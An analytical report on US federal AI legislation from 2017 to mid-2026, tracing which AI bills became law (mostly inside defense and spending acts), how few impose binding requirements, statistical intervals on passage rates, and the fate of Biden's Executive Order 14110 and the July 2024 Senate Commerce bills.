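The claim is false if it covers all AI bills, because the IOGAN Act and the AI Training Act had already become law, each as a standalone bill. It is even further off if provisions inside larger laws count. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* uses a Georgetown University collection that splits large laws into their separate AI provisions. The collection contains 147 provisions or whole laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, with 111 from annual defense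 acts and 36 from 19 other laws. The fiscal 2026 NDAA added 37 more AI sections, according to the Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, for a total of at least 184 by the end of 2025.

The claim is true in two narrower forms. The Take It Down Act is the only AI bill on Steptoe's list that the 119th Congress had enacted as a stand-alone law by August 3, 2026. It also appears to be the only stand-alone federal law since 2017 that explicitly covers AI-generated content and places a binding requirement on private companies. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid notice, whether a camera or an AI system produced it.

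That last detail makes the act a borderline case. The duty falls on platforms that host images and would exist even without deepfakes. The act places no new obligation on AI developers to test or restrict their models. Someone who counts only laws mainly about AI could reasonably exclude it, which would leave no stand-alone AI laws with a binding requirement.

### What the enacted laws require

The table below sorts the best-known measures into binding requirements, agency instructions, and research or training. Several fit more than one type, so the last column gives the main one. The table leaves out most of the individual sections of the defense acts.

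| Measure | How it became law | Source | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First definition of AI in federal law | Fiscal 2019 NDAA | Harris, 2021 | Agency instruction |
| Export financing program covering AI | Fiscal 2020 spending law | Harris, 2021 | Agency instruction |
| IOGAN Act | Alone, 2020 | Harris, 2021 | Research or training |
| AI in Government Act | Fiscal 2021 spending law | Congressional Research Service | Agency instruction |
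| National AI Initiative Act | Fiscal 2021 NDAA | Congressional Research Service | Research or training |
| AI provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act | Part of a broader law, 2022 | Harris, 2023 | Research or training |
| AI Training Act | Alone, 2022 | Harris, 2023 | Research or training |
| Advancing American AI Act | Fiscal 2023 NDAA | Harris, 2023 | Agency instruction |
| AI Security Center at the National Security Agency | Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Emerging Technology Observatory | Agency instruction |
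| Take It Down Act | Alone, 2025 | Steptoe | Binding requirement |

One measure in ten on the list is binding, but the list is too selective to give a rate. The Emerging Technology Observatory also found that very few of the 147 enactments in the larger collection place concrete requirements on AI systems. Most of them commission studies, call for evaluations, support research or training, bring officials and companies together, or order an agency to write further guidance. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the AI laws enacted by May 2025 created broad authority to regulate AI or prohibited any use of it.

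The labels in such collections can suggest stricter rules than the laws contain. The Observatory's example of a "conformity assessment," which usually means checking a product against legal standards, is a section that requires the Pentagon to improve how it decides what to buy. Its example of an "impact assessment" is a requirement that the Coast Guard study whether unmanned vessels would be useful. Some of the provisions tagged as addressing safety are about military systems that must work without GPS. Someone who searched the collection for "safety" would therefore overestimate how much Congress has done about the risks of commercial AI models.

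The collection is also broad in what it counts as related to AI. It includes grants for teaching military cadets in high school, where AI is one of more than ten eligible subjects, and a program for smart-city transportation projects. Harris would probably have treated the cadet grants as a passing mention. The 147 are best read as a count of places where enacted law touches on AI.

Agency instructions can still affect companies. The Advancing American AI Act told the White House budget office to make sure that federal AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights, so companies selling to the government may face new contract terms. A spending package before Congress in January 2026 reserved at least $55 million for AI measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and allowed up to $10 million for the government's center for AI testing and standards, according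 to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None of these provisions requires developers to submit models for testing.

Binding laws are scarce partly because of what the bills proposed. The Congressional Research Service observes that many AI bills in the 118th and 119th Congresses favored voluntary guidelines and reports on evaluations that companies run themselves. The share of AI laws that are binding therefore doesn't measure the chance that a binding bill passes. Estimating that chance requires a count of the binding bills introduced.

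### What small counts can show

So few AI bills became law that one more or one fewer would change the rate a great deal. The 95 percent intervals below show this uncertainty by giving a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. They use the exact binomial method, which treats each bill as an independent trial with the same chance of becoming law.

| Bills counted | Enacted | Share | 95% interval |
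|---|---|---|---|
| 117th, all search results (Harris, 2023) | 6 of 235 | 2.6% | 0.9% to 5.5% |
| 117th, AI focus or AI provision (Harris, 2023) | 6 of 75 | 8.0% | 3.0% to 16.6% |
| 117th, the same with identical bills counted once (Harris, 2023) | 6 of 50 | 12.0% | 4.5% to 24.3% |
| 117th, mainly about AI and enacted alone (Harris, 2023) | 1 of 34 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15.3% |
| 119th to June 2026, two categories (Steptoe) | 1 of 42 | 2.4% | 0.1% to 12.6% |

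If no bill in a group has passed, the observed rate is zero, but the real chance may not be. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit: after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. To see why, suppose each bill has a chance *p* of passing. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 percent:

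*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided interval like those in the table would have an upper end near 3.7/*n*.

None of the 75 AI bills in the 117th Congress became a law that created broad authority to regulate AI or banned a use of it. The rule of three puts the upper limit on a bill's chance of becoming such a law at 3/75, or 4 percent. As a check, if each bill had a 4 percent chance, none of the 75 would become such a law about 4.7 percent of the time, since 0.96⁷⁵ is roughly 0.047.

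However, many of those 75 bills never proposed such a rule, so they are weak evidence about the ones that did. If only 15 of them proposed one, the limit would be 3/15, or 20 percent. A forecaster estimating the odds for a regulatory bill has to use the smaller group, which gives a wider range.

The rule also applies only after every bill has become law or died. By June 2023, none of the 94 AI bills in the 118th Congress had become law, and the rule would give an upper limit of 3.2 percent on the passage rate. But those bills had another year and a half to pass, so counting them as failures then would make the limit too low.

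The weakest assumption behind the intervals is that each bill's outcome is independent of the others. Companion bills succeed or fail together, and party leaders can stop dozens of bills at once by deciding to avoid AI legislation. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show. Steptoe's list has the further problem that a law firm chose the entries, presumably because they interested its clients.

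These data cannot show whether AI bills pass more or less often than other bills. About 3.6 percent of all bills from 2001 to 2015 became law, without any adjustments. The closest AI equivalent, the rate for bills mainly about AI that passed alone, has an interval from 0.1 to 15.3 percent, which extends far below and far above 3.6 percent. Only the count of 50 has an interval entirely above 3.6 percent. It is that high because it removes duplicates and credits large laws for their AI sections, which the rate for all bills does not.

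If AI bills really passed at half the general rate, a study would need about 700 of them from completed Congresses to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The 117th Congress had 34 bills mainly about AI. At that pace, collecting 700 would take about 20 Congresses, or 40 years.

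## 2017-2022: early AI bills that became law inside defense and spending bills

At least six AI bills introduced between 2018 and 2021 failed as standalone bills, but most of their contents became law as part of a defense or spending act. None of these provisions places a binding requirement on private AI developers.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Became law in | Grade of afterlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
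| National Security Commission on AI Act (H.R. 5356, S. 2806) | Stefanik (R); Ernst (R) and Cortez Masto (D) | March and May 2018 | Fiscal 2019 NDAA, August 13, 2018 | Text |
| AI in Government Act (H.R. 2575, S. 1363) | McNerney (D) and Olson (R); Schatz (D) and Gardner (R) | May 2019 | Year-end spending law, December 27, 2020 | Text |
| National AI Initiative Act (H.R. 6216) | Johnson (D) and Lucas (R) | March 2020 | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, January 1, 2021 | Text |
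| National Cloud Computing Task Force Act (S. 3890) | Portman (R) and Heinrich (D) | June 2020 | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, January 1, 2021 | Substance |
| Advancing American AI Innovation Act (S. 3175) | Portman (R) and Rosen (D) | November 2021 | Fiscal 2022 NDAA, December 27, 2021 | Substance |
| Advancing American AI Act (S. 1353) | Peters (D) and Portman (R) | April 2021 | Fiscal 2023 NDAA, December 23, 2022 | Text |

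### A commission on AI and national security

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced H.R. 5356 on March 20, 2018. It would have set up a temporary commission, with a budget of up to $10 million, to review how the United States could keep its lead in AI. Stefanik chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. When she announced the proposal, she said she would try to add it to the fiscal 2019 defense bill (NDAA), according to the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump*.

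The bill itself never left committee. The Speaker referred it to five committees, and the last action listed in ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) is a referral to a research subcommittee on May 22. Less than three months later, President Trump signed the defense act that created the commission.

The two columns below show how wording from Stefanik's bill survived in the law. The left column quotes the bill as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). The right column gives the law as quoted in the commission's own papers, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

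| Part of the sentence | H.R. 5356, March 2018 | Fiscal 2019 NDAA, section 1051 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" | The same words |
| The purpose | "to comprehensively address the national security needs of the Nation, including economic risk", plus any other defense needs | "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States" |

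The law narrowed the commission's job by dropping economic risk from the statement of purpose while keeping national security and defense. A text-matching program would still pair these sentences easily.

Congress cut more from the Senate version. Senators Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, wanted the commission to study workers displaced by AI, copyright infringement and police use of AI. Their draft, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), also guaranteed members the right to publish dissenting opinions. Congress dropped all of this but adopted the Senate's plan for 15 members instead of Stefanik's 11, which gave the leaders of the commerce and intelligence committees their own appointments.

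Congress copied a clause from Stefanik's bill that declared the commission "an independent establishment of the Federal Government". When the commission refused to release its records, the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, and in December 2019 a federal judge relied on the clause to rule that the Freedom of Information Act applied, a result the drafters may not have expected. Congress later created a similar commission for biotechnology in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. The U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) places that body "in the legislative branch", which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

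### The commission as a source of bill text

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) began supplying Congress with provisions well before it finished its work. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its final report was due in March 2021, but in early 2020 it decided to publish recommendations every quarter so that they would be ready for that year's defense and spending bills. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of draft legislative language that members of Congress could offer as amendments.

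The commission also lobbied for its proposals once they were in the defense bill. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reports that the commission pressed Congress to keep two of them in the final fiscal 2021 act: more support for AI research at universities, and a committee of senior defense and intelligence officials to set priorities for emerging technology. The final act said only that the Secretary of Defense "may" set up such a committee, so it did not require one.

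Nineteen of the commission's recommendations went into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, a former spokesperson told the AI newsletter The Batch. They included testing recruits for computational thinking and training personnel staff to hire AI specialists. The fiscal 2022 NDAA, signed on December 27, 2021, was only the 81st law of that Congress, so The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) cannot be right that Congress enacted the commission's recommendations in more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That figure may count bills or individual provisions.

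Stefanik and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the House subcommittee that handled military technology. At a convention in March 2021, she said they had put many of the commission's recommendations into the previous year's NDAA and would do the same with its final report, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*.

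The fiscal 2019 NDAA also created a commission on cybersecurity, which worked in much the same way. In a memo on that commission's lessons, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, advises future commissions to turn their recommendations into draft legislation and to hire staff with long experience in Congress, experience it considers critical to getting recommendations enacted (FDD, 2025).

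### The National AI Initiative Act

The largest AI law of the period began as H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced the bill on March 12, 2020. It proposed nearly $6.5 billion over five years for AI research, education and technical standards. McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, called it Congress's most ambitious attempt yet to advance AI.

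The standalone National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act went to its sponsors' own committee and died there, according to LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). But Congress enacted the act as a separate division of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, less than ten months after the bill was introduced.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced a similar bill, the AI Initiative Act (S. 1558), in May 2019, with $2.2 billion over five years. Another Senate bill, S. 3891, would have had the National Science Foundation set up at least six AI research institutes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2020, according to BillTrack50, but the Senate never passed it. The final act authorized a network of such institutes, so some of what the Senate bills proposed also became law.

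Congress then enacted the defense bill, including its AI provisions, over a veto unrelated to AI. President Trump objected to the fiscal 2021 NDAA mainly because it did not repeal a legal protection for social media companies and required the military to rename bases that honored Confederates. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto on December 28, 2020, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, according to LexBlog. A stand-alone AI research bill would probably have avoided the veto, but it would first have needed floor time at the end of the term.

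The act kept nearly all of the House bill's text. It established a White House office to coordinate AI research and required the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a national advisory committee. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a risk management framework with industry's help. The law firm Wiley notes in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* that the framework is voluntary.

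The act was weaker on funding. It authorized more than $6 billion, close to the amount in the original bill, but agencies still had to compete for the money in each year's spending bills.

### A task force to plan a shared research resource

University researchers often cannot afford the computing power and data that large companies use. In March 2020 the National Security Commission on AI proposed a National AI Research Resource to give them access to both. The commission recommended a task force to plan the resource and a pilot program to start building it.

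In June, Portman and Heinrich introduced S. 3890, the National Cloud Computing Task Force Act, and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill called for experts from universities, government and industry to write a detailed plan for a national computing system, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020*. Congress put the task force into the fiscal 2021 NDAA as part of the National AI Initiative Act.

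The act left out the pilot. Congress agreed to pay for a plan but did not commit to building anything, so supporters later had to introduce new bills to make the resource permanent.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The AI in Government Act took longer. Senators first introduced a version in September 2018, but it died when that Congress ended. The sponsors introduced new versions in both chambers in May 2019. The House passed its version in September 2020, and in December congressional leaders added the act to a law that combined government funding with pandemic relief.

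The act created an AI center at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and much of federal purchasing. It also required the White House budget office to advise agencies on buying and using AI, including how to find and reduce discrimination. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the advice or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to. AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) classifies the act as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

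The law gave the budget office 270 days, until September 2021, to issue its guidance, but the office didn't issue it until March 2024, two and a half years late. An instruction to an agency can therefore count as enacted for years before the agency carries it out.

Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Portman, an Ohio Republican, who led the Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill to build on that law on April 22, 2021. The committee approved the bill, S. 1353, the Advancing American AI Act, three weeks later. The Senate passed it in June as part of the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, a large package on research and competition with China. The House never took up that version.

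Congress put the provisions in a second bill, the fiscal 2023 NDAA, which the Senate approved on December 15, 2022. Four days later the committee filed its formal report on S. 1353, according to LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021). S. 1353 went onto the Senate calendar and died there two weeks later, after its contents had already become law.

The enacted version, printed in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, has four main parts:

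- Agencies must keep an inventory of their uses of AI and publish as much of it as the law allows.
- The budget office must make sure that contracts for AI systems protect privacy, civil rights and government data.
- The Department of Homeland Security must write policies for buying and using AI.
- The budget office must choose four new uses of AI and test them in pilot projects.

Peters and Portman had proposed something close to this. Under their bill, as summarized by Bill Sponsor (2021), the Department of Homeland Security would revise its approval process to give "full consideration" to privacy and civil rights, a phrase that also appears in the law.

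In May 2021, while it was still in the competition package, the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding* (2021) that the proposal set no binding limits on the government's use of AI and did little for people harmed by such systems. The sponsors had not proposed such limits, so the later negotiations over the defense bill do not explain why the law lacks them.

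In the same NDAA, Congress used purchasing rules to put pressure on companies. From December 2027, the act bars agencies from buying electronics that contain certain restricted semiconductors, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*. A supplier can keep using the chips but will lose federal customers.

Portman succeeded much faster with S. 3175, which he and Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, introduced on November 4, 2021. The bill proposed a pilot program for sharing military data with companies that develop AI for the Pentagon. It became law 53 days later as part of the fiscal 2022 NDAA, as the Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA* reports. The Lobby's page on the bill, *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2021* (2021), still lists its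 signature into law as "pending".

### Two executive orders

President Trump signed two executive orders on AI during his first term. The first, Executive Order 13859, signed on February 11, 2019, announced an "American AI Initiative" and directed agencies to prioritize AI research and make more government data available to researchers. Few AI bills were pending at the time, because a new Congress had begun only five weeks earlier and all the AI bills from the previous one had lapsed.

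The order also led federal officials to count their AI research spending for the first time, according to the NSCAI recommendations. Agencies had requested $973 million for AI research outside defense in fiscal 2020, and the commission used that figure as the baseline when it urged Congress to double such funding. Nearly two years after the order, the National AI Initiative Act made coordinating federal AI research a legal duty. The act's name and purpose suggest that the order influenced it, but members of Congress had their own reasons to support AI research, and the commission was pressing them to act.

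The second order's influence is much clearer. Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, 24 days before the AI in Government Act, which had already passed the House, became law. The order set out principles for agencies that use AI and required them to keep inventories of those uses. Two years later, the Advancing American AI Act required the inventories by law for five years. It also cited the order by name and required the budget office to consider its principles.

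The law also reuses some of the order's wording. The order excluded AI inside common commercial products "such as word processors or map navigation systems", and the law excludes any common commercial product with AI inside, "such as a word processor or map navigation system".

The 2020 order had itself taken its definition of AI from the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Because Congress put the inventory rule into law, a later president could not revoke it.

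### Bills that passed alone, and the CHIPS and Science Act

Two small AI bills became law on their own, without being attached to a larger bill. One was the IOGAN Act, S. 2904, which Cortez Masto introduced in November 2019 and Trump signed on December 23, 2020. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, a technique then common for making deepfakes, in which one AI model produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. The act requires the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on standards for detecting it.

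Senators Peters and Portman introduced the AI Training Act, S. 2551, in July 2021, and it became law on October 17, 2022. It requires the White House budget office to provide training on the benefits and risks of AI for federal employees who buy technology. Like the six bills in the table, both of these bills had bipartisan support and assigned duties only to agencies. Their success suggests that such bills can sometimes pass on their own if no senator objects.

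The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 was far larger, with more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry. Its research provisions go back to the Endless Frontier Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, first introduced in May 2020. They proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. The final law created the directorate and put AI first on its list of ten technologies, but authorized only about $20 billion for it.

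Even the reduced amounts were only authorizations. For fiscal 2024, the act authorized about $15.6 billion for the entire National Science Foundation, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion.

### Two bills that failed

The FUTURE of AI Act would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it as S. 2217 in December 2017, and Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 4625. Like the successful bills, it had sponsors from both parties, cost little and required nothing of companies, but it died in committee.

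However, later laws reused parts of the bill. Its five-part definition of AI covered, among other things, systems that work "without significant human oversight". Three months later, Stefanik's bill used a tightened version, which Congress put into the fiscal 2019 NDAA. The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act both refer to that definition. The National AI Initiative Act revived the proposal for an advisory committee and again made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for setting it up.

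Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019 as S. 1108 and H.R. 2231. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to make companies assess their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and privacy risks. The requirement would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, companies with data on more than a million people, and data brokers of any size.

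The sponsors reintroduced Senator Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not enacted any version. The AI in Government Act addresses some of the same concerns about discrimination, but only in systems that agencies use. It also predates Wyden's bill, so the similarity is not evidence that a weakened form of his bill survived.

### What the survivors had in common

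All six bills in the table gave duties to government bodies and had sponsors from both parties. Many sponsors also held committee posts that could help their bills pass. Johnson and Lucas led the committee with jurisdiction over their bill, and Peters and Portman led the one with jurisdiction over theirs. These leaders could have kept the provisions out of a defense bill by refusing to waive jurisdiction, but they had written the provisions themselves.

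Most of the provisions were also cheap or temporary. The commission had a $10 million limit and an end date. The AI center at the General Services Administration relied on existing staff and expired after five years, and the inventory requirement also lasts five years. The National AI Initiative Act is the exception on cost because it authorized billions of dollars, but it did not itself appropriate the money.

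Companies had little reason to object to these bills and sometimes stood to gain from them. *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), from the House Science Committee Democrats, lists Amazon Web Services and BSA, a software industry group, as endorsers of the bill. More research funding means more trained graduates for technology companies to hire and more customers for cloud computing.

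Relevance to defense mattered less than the use of defense bills suggests. It clearly helped Stefanik's commission and the military data program. But the Advancing American AI Act became law in a defense bill even though it exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and exempts the Pentagon from its inventory rule. So did the National AI Initiative Act, which mostly concerns civilian research.

The table includes only bills that became law, so it cannot show whether these common features explain their success. The features do not guarantee passage, since the FUTURE of AI Act had most of them and failed. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had only Democratic lead sponsors and would have imposed costs on a wide range of companies. Its failure does not show which was the greater obstacle, or whether a bipartisan bill with the same duties would have done better.

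## 2023-2024: many bills, few laws and a broad executive order

ChatGPT appeared five weeks before the 118th Congress opened in January 2023, and AI soon became one of the busiest subjects of the term. Members held hearings in both chambers and introduced hundreds of AI bills, but none that would bind AI developers or online platforms became law. The only federal duty aimed at developers of the largest models came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked less than fifteen months later.

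### Forums, a roadmap and a task force

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began by educating senators about AI. He and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups briefed senators. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman were among the guests at the first forum.

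The four senators published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a roadmap titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. On regulation, they mostly listed subjects for the committees to consider, including elections, privacy, liability, transparency and protection against AI risks. The roadmap contained no bill text, so the committees still had to write or finish the bills, with less than eight months of the term left.

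The House started later, when its leaders appointed a bipartisan task force in February 2024 under two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The task force published 89 recommendations on December 17, 2024, seventeen days before the Congress ended, so only the next Congress could use them. In 2026, Lieu and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals from the report in the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), according to Steptoe.

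That bill also shows how committee boundaries delay broad AI legislation. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) records that the Speaker referred it to seven committees, from Agriculture to Ways and Means. The CREATE AI Act, which covers only one of that bill's subjects, research computing, went to the Science Committee alone. The Federal Bar Association counts more than two dozen committees with some jurisdiction over AI, and a package that covers many subjects gives many chairs a chance to delay it.

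### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, while the Senate forums were still under way. It gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, and several resembled bills Congress had not acted on.

The closest match was the CREATE AI Act, introduced in both chambers that July. It would have established the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing and data service for researchers. Congress had funded only a plan for the service in 2020. The order required the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot within 90 days, and the pilot opened in January 2024. This gave researchers some of what the bill would have provided, but no law made the program permanent.

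Another pending bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would have made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The president could not impose that duty on the whole industry by order, so he made it a condition of federal research grants that scientists buy from suppliers that screen.

For the developers of the most capable models, Biden did impose a duty. He relied on the Defense Production Act, the law better known for letting presidents direct scarce supplies. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defense depends on. Under the order, a company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The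 reports had to cover three matters:

- the company's training activities and how it protected them from theft or sabotage
- who owned the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for training runs in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use only part of that speed and would take longer.

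This requirement was binding but limited. Companies did not need a license or a minimum test score, and they could release a model even after reporting an alarming result. The Commerce Department first collected information through surveys in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed an order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

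Much of the rest outlasted the revocation. The White House budget office had issued its guidance on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, partly to carry out the order and partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it. Revoking the order did not remove that duty, so the office wrote replacement memos in April 2025. The Federal Bar Association notes that they keep a good deal of the earlier policy, including its emphasis on trustworthy AI. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the DNA screening rules. The research pilot also kept running. MacKenzie wrote in June 2026 that the National Science Foundation had operated it for the past two years, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

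The AI Safety Institute also survived. The Commerce Department had announced it two days after Biden signed the order, as a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would test advanced models and write voluntary guidance. The order does not mention the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The technology news site FedScoop points out that Congress still had not authorized it, so a later secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

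### The ten bills of July 31, 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee made the term's most serious attempt to turn the roadmap into law. It planned to take up some of the bills in May 2024, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, but pulled them, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). It approved them on July 31, just before the August recess of an election year.

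Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) identifies ten AI bills from that day. Omaar (2024) counted eight in *Policy Highlights, Week of July 29, 2024*. The ten make a useful sample because nobody knew at the time which would succeed.

They passed the committee easily. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records a roll call vote on only one, the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7. Senators approved five others in a single voice vote on a block of 24 bills, some of them unrelated to AI. Those five included the Take It Down Act, the only one of the ten that has since become law.

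The next table lists each bill's Senate number in 2024 and its successor in the 119th Congress. The last column shows the latest action as of late June 2026, according to Steptoe's tracker and the House Science Committee's records.

| Bill | What it would do | New version | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (S. 4569) | Ban publishing intimate images without consent and make platforms remove them | S. 146 | Law since May 19, 2025 |
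| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Establish the National AI Research Resource | H.R. 2385, S. 4441 | House committee approved H.R. 2385 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Put the AI Safety Institute in statute | S. 3952 | Introduced; House committee approved a related bill, H.R. 9363 |
| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Fund AI scholarships and training | H.R. 5351 | House committee approved it |
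| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Write voluntary guidelines for checking developers' claims about their systems | S. 2615 | Introduced |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Set up government facilities for testing AI | S. 1633 | Introduced |
| Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Help US companies take part in setting technical standards | S. 1269 | Introduced |
| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Produce training materials | S. 3888 | Introduced |
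| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | S. 1699, H.R. 7151 | Introduced |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Require disclosures and reports on high-impact AI | None on Steptoe's list | Died in January 2025 |

The last bill, by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, may have a successor that is missing from Steptoe's selective list. The eight pending bills can still become law until the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

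| Outcome | Bills | Share | Grade of afterlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted in the 118th Congress | 0 | 0% | – |
| Enacted alone after reintroduction | 1 | 10% | Text |
| Enacted whole inside another law | 0 found | 0% | – |
| Reintroduced and still pending | 8 | 80% | At least substance |
| No successor found | 1 | 10% | None found |

Two of the eight pending bills, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, also overlap with programs that the executive branch already runs. Executive action therefore covers part of what 20 percent of the bills in the group propose. Biden's order created the research pilot while the CREATE AI Act was pending, and the institute existed before the Future of AI Innovation Act was introduced, so the president did not copy a dead bill in either case.

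The grade for the eight pending bills is cautious. Much of their wording has probably survived, since the new versions keep the old titles and do nearly the same things, but only a comparison of the full texts would prove it. The zero for bills enacted inside other laws is an inference from the fact that sponsors were still seeking passage of all eight in 2026, which they would have little reason to do if Congress had already enacted them in full. Individual sections may still have entered the fiscal 2025 or 2026 defense acts.

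An idea can also advance faster in another bill. The small business bill had not moved in the Senate by June 2026, but in February the House had passed a different bill, H.R. 3679, which would have NIST develop resources to help small businesses use AI.

All ten bills failed in the 118th Congress, a poor result by the standards of earlier Congresses. Volden and Wiseman found that 31 percent of Senate bills that got this far became law, either alone or inside another law, in each of the two Congresses from 2017 to 2020. If each of the ten bills had independently had a 31 percent chance, all of them would have failed only about 2.4 percent of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024). But their chances were not independent, because the bills reached the Senate floor together, with five months left in the Congress, and faced some of the same opponents.

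Two of the ten bills had binding requirements. The Take It Down Act became law, and the Thune-Klobuchar bill has no known successor. Mintz wrote that only the Take It Down Act would change substantive law and that the others authorized studies, coordination and training materials, but the firm's own summary lists disclosure and reporting duties in the Thune-Klobuchar bill. The other eight bills, which imposed no requirements on companies, have all been reintroduced, but none has passed.

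### The package that never formed

Schumer suggested adding bills on election deepfakes to the funding bill due in September 2024 and other AI legislation to the annual defense act in December. Congress passed a funding bill and a defense act, but neither included the election deepfake bills, the institute or the research resource.

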